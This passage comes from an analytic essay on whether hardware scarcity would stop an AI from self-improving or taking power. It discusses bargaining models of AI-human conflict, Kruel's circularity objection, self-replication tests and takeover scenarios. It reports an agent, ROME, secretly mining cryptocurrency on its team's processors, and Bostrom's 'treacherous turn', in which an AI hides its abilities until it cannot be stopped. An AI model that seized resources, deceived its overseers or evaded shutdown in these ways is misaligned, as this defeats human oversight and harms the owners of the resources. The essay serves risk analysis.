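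If each of these workers needed as much memory as one of the frontier-model agents in Epoch AI's estimate, a thousand would use a negligible part of the world's supply, but a million would use between 0.6% and 3% of the memory shipped through 2027. That much hardware would be difficult to hide. It would also be harder to get than when METR wrote, because memory and rented computing power have since become scarce. Once people knew about the agents, cloud companies and chip makers could check their customers more carefully, which might shut the agents out of most of the supply. So even without a decisive barrier, such agents might not be able to compete with a large company.

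In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published RepliBench, a set of tests for some of the abilities an agent would need to copy itself. The best models could do many of the separate tasks, including setting up rented computers, but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably. The institute concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat. AI has improved a great deal since, so the results are a better guide to the obstacles than to what agents can do in late 2026.

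In one reported case, an agent did take computing resources without permission. A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba was training an agent known as ROME when a firewall detected suspicious activity on the team's servers. The team found that the agent had used some of the processors to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. This is evidence that an agent can misuse hardware without instructions. But the agent diverted processors that its owner had already supplied, and the owner noticed. Acquiring new hardware and keeping it would be much harder.

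### Trade or conflict

If the owners refused, an AI could offer them something in return or try to take what they had. Political scientists study a similar choice with the bargaining model of war. War destroys lives and resources, so there should usually be a peaceful deal that both sides prefer. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to AI and humanity, and argues that they might still fail to reach or keep such a deal.

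Suppose everything at stake is worth 1, the AI would win a war with probability p, and war would reduce each side's payoff by c. The AI then expects p − c from fighting, and humans expect 1 − p − c. Both sides do better with any peaceful deal that gives the AI between p − c and p + c.

Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.2 now and 0.8 later, and war costs each side 0.1.

| | Now | Later |
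|---|---|---|
| AI's chance of winning | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| What the AI expects from war | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| What humans expect from war | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Human share in a deal that both prefer to war | 0.7–0.9 | 0.1–0.3 |

The AI might promise humans a share of 0.8 forever. But once it was stronger, it could expect 0.7 from fighting and would have no reason to settle for less, leaving humans at most 0.3. If humans foresee this and can't hold the AI to its promise, they do better by fighting now, which gives them an expected 0.7. Both sides would prefer the original deal, but humans can't trust it. In this two-stage version, the problem arises whenever the AI's chance of winning rises by more than the two sides' combined cost of war. Here it rises by 0.6, and the combined cost is 0.2.

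The AI could try to solve the problem by making concessions in advance. Suppose a fraction w of the total value comes before the AI gets stronger, and the AI lets humans have all of it. Humans then get at most w + 0.3(1 − w), which is at least 0.7 only if w is about 0.57 or more. Early concessions can therefore keep the peace only if most of the value comes before the AI gets stronger.

Goldstein thinks rapid gains in AI capability would make this problem worse. He also worries that neither side would know how strong the other was, because AI abilities are hard to measure. For example, humans might believe the AI has a 0.2 chance of winning a conflict and give up at most 0.3 of what is in dispute, while the AI believes its chance is 0.5 and demands at least 0.4. No deal would then be acceptable to both. Measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how fast they grow would reduce both risks.

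Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib have also proposed giving AI systems some basic legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, so that trade is worth more to an AI than conflict. People would lose some of the protection that legal title now gives them, but the AI would have more reason to respect what remains. The proposal helps only if the AI expects people to keep honouring its rights, and if people can still enforce their own once the AI is strong.

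The simple model leaves out several things that matter here. It treats the stake as fixed, but trade with an AI might make everyone much richer. If the total grew more than 2.3-fold, a share of 0.3 later would be worth more to humans than 0.7 now. If they could keep only 0.1, the total would have to grow more than sevenfold. (Humans who won an early war might get some of this growth anyway, by building an AI they could control.)

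The model also treats humanity as a single player. But the company that owns an AI earns money from its growth while others bear much of the risk, so the company may have less reason than anyone else to switch the AI off, even though it is best able to. Humans would also lose much less by switching off an AI in its owner's data centre than by fighting a war, at least before the AI can resist. Finally, the model assumes that the AI is a unified agent that wants as large a share as possible, which may not be true of current AI systems.

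### Would an AI refuse to build a stronger one?

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans suggested that an AI might restrain itself from taking resources, because the helpers it would need might also take resources from the AI. The paper starts from Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and places it in a "jungle" economy, where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. People have strengths from 0 to 1, and the AI begins at 0 with no resources. It can become stronger, but reaching a strength of s takes c(s) in resources.

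To keep growing, the AI has to take enough from people weaker than itself to pay for the next increase in strength. Let f(s) be the resources that people of strength s hold. At every strength y, the AI then needs

∫₀^y f(s) ds > c(y + dy).

This is another version of the condition that G(H) must exceed H. Gans noted that c(0) must equal 0, so that the AI can take something from the weakest person without using anything up. Otherwise it could never start, which is the circularity objection in mathematical form. If the condition holds and each increase in strength brings in more than it uses up, the AI ends up with everything.

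Gans also assumed that an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in it. If the paperclip AI switched on such a helper, the helper would be stronger than its creator and would use all the resources for its own goal of gaining more power, leaving none for making paperclips. A superintelligent paperclip AI would foresee this and leave the helper switched off. It could still use a research AI, which has no power to take resources from it. Gans concluded that the paperclip AI would get resources only by voluntary trade and would leave nobody worse off.

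The argument cleverly gives the first AI the same reason to fear the next one that people have to fear the first. But the AI may not need a helper with a different goal. Gans admitted that he could not rule out an AI that improves itself while keeping its original goal, and that the danger returns if such an AI is possible. Extra hardware makes this more serious because an AI with more chips can run more copies of itself. If the copies share its goal, it gains power without creating a rival.

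Gans also considered whether the AI could give the helper the goal of serving it. He replied that the helper might never be sure it had done enough, so it would keep gathering power and refuse to switch itself off. That worry is reasonable, but the AI might still take the risk. Suppose it could make a million paperclips by trading. If it switched on the helper instead, it would make a billion if the helper stayed loyal and none if the helper turned against it. An AI that cared only about the expected number of paperclips would switch on the helper whenever the chance of loyalty was above 1 in 1,000.

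People are in a similar position, yet companies are trying to build AI systems more capable than people, although many researchers doubt that anyone knows how to control them. The companies may think the risk is small, or fear that a competitor will go first. An AI facing rivals could reason the same way. Gans assumed a superintelligence that fully understands the consequences, so his argument gives little reason to expect restraint from AI systems that are still becoming superintelligent.

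His conclusion about trade is also too optimistic. An AI that takes nothing by force can still bid up the price of memory and electricity or push down wages, leaving some people worse off. The jungle model is too pessimistic in another way, because it doesn't allow the weak to join forces. People do this through towns, courts and governments, and an AI strong enough to rob any one person might still lose to all of them together.

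## What can be inferred from supposing a superintelligence exists

Gans assumed that a superintelligent AI exists and asked what it would do. Many arguments about hardware make the same assumption. It can help us work out how a superintelligence would behave, but some people go further and conclude that hardware limits could not prevent one from appearing.

### The gap in the argument

The disputed inference has three steps.

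1. Suppose a superintelligence exists.
2. It could obtain any hardware it wanted.
3. So hardware limits would not stop a superintelligence from arising.

Few people state the argument this directly, but lukeprog came close when he answered Hawkins's point about slow training by describing a superintelligence that already had billions of sub-agents on the internet.

Even if step 2 is true, step 3 doesn't follow, because step 2 is about an AI that is already superintelligent, while step 3 depends on what weaker AIs can do. Similarly, a billionaire could easily raise the money to start an airline, but this doesn't mean that lack of money never stops anyone from becoming a billionaire.

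In the earlier notation, step 3 requires G(H) to exceed H at every stage on the way to superintelligence. We can't infer anything about the earlier stages from a very large G(H) at the end.

One could make step 2 true by definition by saying that an AI unable to get hardware would not count as superintelligent. Branwen hints at this definition in asking how intelligent an AI could be if it couldn't get out of a single computer. But on that definition, we can't know whether a superintelligence will arise until we know whether an AI can get the hardware, which is the question in dispute.

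A weaker conclusion does follow. If a superintelligence exists and step 2 is true, hardware limits will not hold it back from then on. That matters to anyone deciding whether to build one.

### Kruel's circularity objection

Kruel raised this problem in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a LessWrong post that came before *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*. He suggested that an AI without advanced nanotechnology might have to buy shares in chip makers and get them to produce more or better processors. It would need people's help with many tasks and would have to manipulate them without its creators noticing.

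All of this takes intelligence, and the AI would have only the intelligence it started with. It couldn't use improved abilities to get the resources, because it would need those resources to improve itself. Kruel concluded that it would have to acquire the resources slowly.

Kruel also considered an AI that invents nanotechnology and tricks people into building a molecular assembler for it. The project would involve many manufacturers, and he expected people to ask questions and soon become suspicious. An AI that could coordinate a worldwide conspiracy might prevent this, but an AI still looking for its first resources would not yet be able to do that.

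Kruel was right about the first improvement, which an AI has to make with the abilities and hardware it already has. After that, it can use what it has gained to get resources for the next improvement. New companies have a similar problem, since they need money to make the products that will earn them money. They usually solve it by starting small or borrowing.

A commenter on Kruel's post suggested that an AI could also use a convincing business plan or a fake company to borrow a significant share of the world's resources, then repay the loans after improving itself or seize power. People sometimes raise large sums for companies that turn out to be fraudulent, so an AI of roughly human ability might do the same. But no human has borrowed anywhere near a significant share of the world's resources that way.

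### A worked example

Whether the circle stops an AI depends on how large each step is. The figures here are invented. Each is a total, so an AI that can obtain 10 units of hardware has 10 units altogether.

| AI's level | Hardware it can obtain | Hardware the next level needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | It reaches level 2 |
| 2 | 30 | 50 | It is 20 units short |
| 3 | 1,000 | Not relevant yet | Nobody builds it |

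Growth stops at level 2. A level-3 AI could easily obtain the missing 20 units, but there is no level-3 AI to do it.

If an owner supplies the 20 units, growth continues. The owner may have good reason to, since level 3 would bring in 970 more units than level 2 can. If the owner could keep all 970, supplying the 20 would be worthwhile on average whenever the chance of success was above 20/970, or about 2%. A future AI's potential abilities can therefore affect whether it comes to exist, but only because someone who already has resources expects to benefit. An AI outside its owner's control can't count on that support.

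Small changes to the example can also close the gap or stop growth earlier.

| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
| Level 2 can obtain 30 units every year and keep them | It has 50 after 20 months |
| Better software halves the hardware that level 3 needs each year | 30 units are enough after about nine months |
| There is a level 2.5, which needs 28 units and can obtain 60 | The AI reaches level 3 in two smaller steps |
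| Other buyers leave only 7 units for level 1 | Growth never starts |

Kruel's objection is therefore strongest when the steps are large and the AI cannot save or borrow. An AI that can save, wait or improve in small steps may get past its hardware limits, though more slowly than people usually imagine when they talk about an intelligence explosion.

### When "if" becomes "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised a broader habit of reasoning in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. Writers would begin with something that might become possible, drop the "if", and conclude that one of its consequences needed attention now. Nordmann called this "foreshortening the conditional".

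One of Nordmann's examples is about ageing. If people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. Nordmann accepted this conditional, but it easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts that research will soon stop ageing is complicit in murder. Similarly, "a superintelligence could get the chips" can turn into "chips will not be a problem".

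Nordmann also objected to treating trends as guarantees. Draft minutes from a workshop on brain–computer interfaces reported that patients could transmit 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, compared with 2 bits a minute in 2002. The minutes suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020. But two measurements four years apart fit very different forecasts. If the speed had kept rising by the same amount each year, it would have reached only about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or 22 letters. If it had kept growing by the same factor, it would have passed a million bits a minute, far faster than anyone speaks. Anyone who expects an AI's hardware to keep doubling likewise has to explain what will produce the next doubling.

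He contrasted these arguments with the debate about global warming, in which people first looked for evidence that the trend was real and then for ways to slow it, rather than starting with an ethics for life under water. For an AI's hardware, the equivalent evidence would cover prices, delivery times and who controls the chips.

He also distinguishes between what the laws of nature allow and what people can actually build. A chip close to Landauer's limit may be physically possible even though nobody knows how to make one. Debates about AI involve a third category, what a superintelligence could build. This may include things that neither we nor any earlier AI could build.

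Nordmann criticized Bostrom, among others. Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption", so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of treating two possibilities as equally likely because neither was certain. That seems unfair, since Bostrom asked readers only to take the possibility seriously. Human-level AI by 2050 also looks much less remote now than it did in 2007. But Nordmann was right that being unable to rule something out is only a reason to look for evidence about it, not evidence that it will happen.

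### Newport's Tyrannosaurus

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. According to Newport, Yudkowsky explained why superintelligent machines would be disastrous but never how people would build them. Newport compares this to a talk at a bioethics conference about the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would first want to know why the speaker thought anyone was close to cloning one.

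Newport thinks that after the release of ChatGPT, many people who worried about AI went from asking what would happen if a superintelligence existed to asking what would happen when it did. If pressed, he says, they answer that an AI slightly smarter than people would build a smarter one, which would build one smarter still. He calls this a sleight of hand that saves them from explaining how to build such a machine.

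That is a fair criticism of anyone who predicts a series of ever smarter machines without checking each step. But researchers can check the steps, and Cunningham and colleagues have tried to. Newport also wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce programs more advanced than basic demonstrations. That claim is out of date, given the productivity gains Anthropic's engineers have since reported.

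A commenter addressed as Steven works on the safety of superintelligence but doubts that language models will lead to it. In reply to the comparison, Steven argued that people should certainly be giving talks about fences if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus and some founders of the field warned that it might wipe out humanity.

Steven also argued that superintelligence is possible because human brains work by some set of algorithms, which chips could run faster and on a larger scale. He said this would produce superintelligence even without an AI improving itself. Another commenter replied that mind reading should also be possible in principle, but nobody seems close to it. Steven's argument is a good reason to think superintelligence is physically possible, but it doesn't establish how much hardware the larger scale would take or who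 would provide it.

### What a conditional is good for

Steven's point about fences shows why it can make sense to start by supposing that a superintelligence exists. Engineers work out what an earthquake would do to a bridge without predicting when one will happen. In the same way, people can ask what a superintelligence would do with its hardware, as long as they remember that its existence is an assumption. The chance of a disaster caused by a superintelligence is

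P(disaster) = P(it arises) × P(disaster, if it arises).

Supposing that a superintelligence exists helps us estimate only the chance that it would cause a disaster if it arose. If that chance is 90%, the overall chance of such a disaster is about 1% when a superintelligence has a 1% chance of arising, and 45% when it has a 50% chance. Evidence about hardware mainly affects the chance that a superintelligence arises. Yudkowsky could be right about how dangerous one would be without having said anything about how likely it is to arise.

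Nordmann did not object to thought experiments as such. Descartes imagined a demon that deceived him about everything he perceived, and philosophers have learned from the story without believing in the demon. Armin Grunwald, who also writes about the ethics of nanotechnology, responded to the criticism by arguing that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. He called such speculation "explorative philosophy" rather than applied ethics.

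### Abilities beyond our understanding

A defender of the disputed inference may admit that nobody can explain how an AI would get the hardware, but say it would find a way people can't imagine. Kruel anticipated this answer and asked whether the unknown method was supposed to be magic.

The legal scholar John Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, examined a related argument from a separate debate, about whether testing can show that an AI is safe. Some critics of Bostrom had suggested testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well many times. Bostrom replied that a hostile AI could behave well, or hide some of its abilities, until it was too strong to stop. He called the later change in its behaviour a "treacherous turn".

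Danaher compared the reply to sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. People who doubt God's existence point to suffering that seems to serve no purpose. Sceptical theists answer that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so we can't infer that the suffering is pointless. In both cases, the existence of a far superior mind prevents us from drawing an ordinary conclusion from what we see.

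Danaher worried about the implication that if an AI might be hiding its abilities, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might already have been superintelligent and waiting for its chance. He thought one could conclude either that this is so absurd that people should drop or revise the idea of a treacherous turn, or that Bostrom is right and people should be even more worried than he is and stop AI research altogether. Danaher did not settle on either conclusion, but he thought the debate suffered from an "absurdly low modal standard", which gives great weight to merely possible events. He was sympathetic to concerns about AI and wanted to improve the arguments for them.

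His criticism is even more relevant to hardware. An AI could hide an ability it already has by not using it, but to get hardware it has to succeed in the outside world. If we can't understand what a superintelligence would do, we can't be confident that its plan would work, because there may be obstacles we can't imagine either.

Methods we can't imagine would also be available mainly to an AI already far beyond us. In the worked example, the AI gets stuck at level 2. If that is roughly human level, we have a good idea of what it could do, because we know what capable people and companies can do with similar resources. The methods we can't imagine would come at level 3, which the AI has not reached.

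An important exception is an AI whose abilities are very uneven. Chess programs beat every human player long before AI could write a decent essay. Similarly, an AI of roughly human ability overall might be far better than people at breaking into computers, and could then obtain much more hardware than its overall ability suggests. Testing how well an AI can break into computers would show whether it is such an exception.

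### Alternative routes or joint requirements?

Muehlhauser gave another reason not to worry about any one obstacle. In a draft that Kruel quotes in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, he compared an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets, which can happen in many ways. He thought people tend to underestimate how likely such events are.

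Kruel replied with an example about a woman called Mary, who will buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry, is thirsty or needs a coffee machine. But however many of these reasons she has, she can't buy anything unless she has money and the shop is open.

Suppose an AI has k independent routes to the hardware it needs, each with probability p, and all of them depend on some shared requirement that has probability c. The chance of success is

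P = c × [1 − (1 − p)^k].

With p = 0.2 and c = 0.5, this gives the following results.

| Number of routes | Chance that at least one works, if the requirement is met | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 49% | 24% |
| 10 | 89% | 45% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 49.9% |

Adding more routes raises the chance of success a lot at first, but never above 50%. If an AI is outside its owner's control, every route may depend on going unnoticed, but an AI run by a company doesn't need to hide.

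Commenters thought Kruel had set up a false choice. One pointed out that any yes-or-no outcome can be written either as a list of alternatives or as a list of requirements. Another said Kruel had shown only that there might be many requirements, because he hadn't worked out what they were. He gave a list of premises the following year in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*.

A long list can be misleading too. Kruel quotes Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who observed that one can rephrase any prediction so that it sounds as if it depends on indefinitely many conditions. If we divide an event with a 50% chance into ten steps, the steps must have an average chance of about 93%, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. Someone who considers each step separately might think 70% sounds generous, but would then give the whole event less than a 3% chance.

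Both sides are partly right about an AI that grows in stages, because it needs only one route to work at each level but has to get through every level. If it has a 90% chance at each of ten levels, its chance of passing all ten is about 35%. The chances are unlikely to be equal, though, because each success makes the AI more capable. If its chances are 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% at four successive levels, the overall chance is about 38%, and most of the failures happen at the first level. In that case, the AI's abilities at the start matter much more than those it would have near the end.

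### AI that already has a large cluster

Kruel imagined an AI that begins with few resources, but today's leading AI systems run on their developers' large computing clusters. In the worked example, the owner may already have installed 50 units to train models and serve customers. A level-2 AI could then reach level 3 without obtaining any hardware itself.

This largely answers the circularity objection for the early steps, but it doesn't show that growth will continue indefinitely. If level 4 needs 1,500 units and level 3 can obtain only 1,000, growth stops at level 3 instead of level 2. The cluster's owner may also choose to earn money from customers now rather than spend most of its chips on research.

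A commenter on Kruel's earlier post argued that an AI might not need to improve itself to be dangerous, because it could gain power by spreading through the enormous amount of existing hardware without becoming more intelligent. That is a serious concern, but about a different outcome, since many copies of a level-2 AI could do great harm without ever building a level-3 AI. They would still have to take their hardware from its owners or persuade the owners to share it.

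### Does the objection also assume its conclusion?

Critics can make the same kind of mistake. If they say an AI can't get hardware because people will stop it, they assume that people will notice, want to stop it and be able to. Those assumptions need evidence as much as the claim that an AI would succeed.

A weakness of the worked example is that growth stops only because the level-2 AI can obtain no more than 30 units, a limit that could just as easily have been 60 if people had been less careful.

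Human resistance succeeds in the example because the number chosen was 30, and it would have failed with 60. Invented numbers can illustrate how the argument works, but we would need evidence to know where a real AI would stop.

Kruel did give reasons for expecting resistance. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* he argued that an AI isn't a black box, so it can't lie to people who can inspect its algorithms. He also argued that an AI can improve itself without losing its goals only if it can predict how its improved versions will behave. If it can do that, its creators should be able to use the same methods to predict what the AI will do.

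The first argument looks weaker now, because developers can look at every number in a large neural network but still can't reliably read its goals from those numbers. The dilemma is a better argument, but an AI might escape it by understanding its own goals in a way that its creators can't, or by accepting the risk of changing them. Companies already build new AI systems without being able to fully predict their behavior.

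ROME's developers detected its cryptocurrency mining, which gives some support to Kruel's expectation that creators would notice. But we can infer little from one detected attempt about how many go undetected. And if a company runs the AI, it may notice what the AI is doing and not resist, because it may be pleased that the AI has found a way to get more chips.

### What a scenario has to specify

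Whether hardware would stop an AI depends at least on its ability, its starting resources, its owner's aims, its rivals and the time available. The table gives two invented scenarios for the same AI.

| | Company-run AI | AI outside its owner's control |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Matches the company's best researchers | The same |
| Starting resources | A one-gigawatt data centre | 1,000 rented chips |
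| Owner's aims | Growth, with all income spent on hardware | To find the AI and switch it off |
| Rivals | Two companies with similar AI and budgets | Established cloud customers |
| Time | Two years | Three months before the owner finds it |

Asking only whether "an AI" could get more hardware ignores nearly all the differences between these cases. We could infer almost nothing about the AI on rented chips from evidence that the company could double its hardware.

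A scenario should describe the AI's ability more exactly than "smarter than people". Kruel asked whether a chimpanzee's brain would quickly reach human-level intelligence if it ran a million times faster. It probably would not, so the scenario should state whether extra hardware makes the AI better at thinking or only faster. It should also cover the practical abilities the AI needs to get hardware, such as negotiating contracts or passing identity checks.

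Rivals matter because they may have equally capable AI. Suppose a level-2 AI could obtain 30 units if it had no rivals. If two equal rivals also bid for those units, each of the three might get only 10, and the first AI's gap to level 3 would grow from 20 units to 40. People who imagine a single AI facing an unprepared world leave out such competition.

Time affects both how much an AI can save and how often it can improve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) highlights the "generation time", the time taken to go once around the feedback loop from better AI to better AI research. The paper argues that growth towards infinity at a definite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without doing this.

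Suppose, for example, that each round of improvement takes three months, and that the first round doubles an AI's ability, the second triples it, the third quadruples it and so on. After eight rounds, the AI is 362,880 times as capable as when it started. Its ability grows faster than exponentially but remains finite, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. Its ability could become infinite by a certain date only if the rounds got shorter without limit, which is impossible if each one has to wait for a delivery of chips. The company-run AI has time for eight rounds in its two years, while the AI on rented chips has time for only one before its owner finds it.
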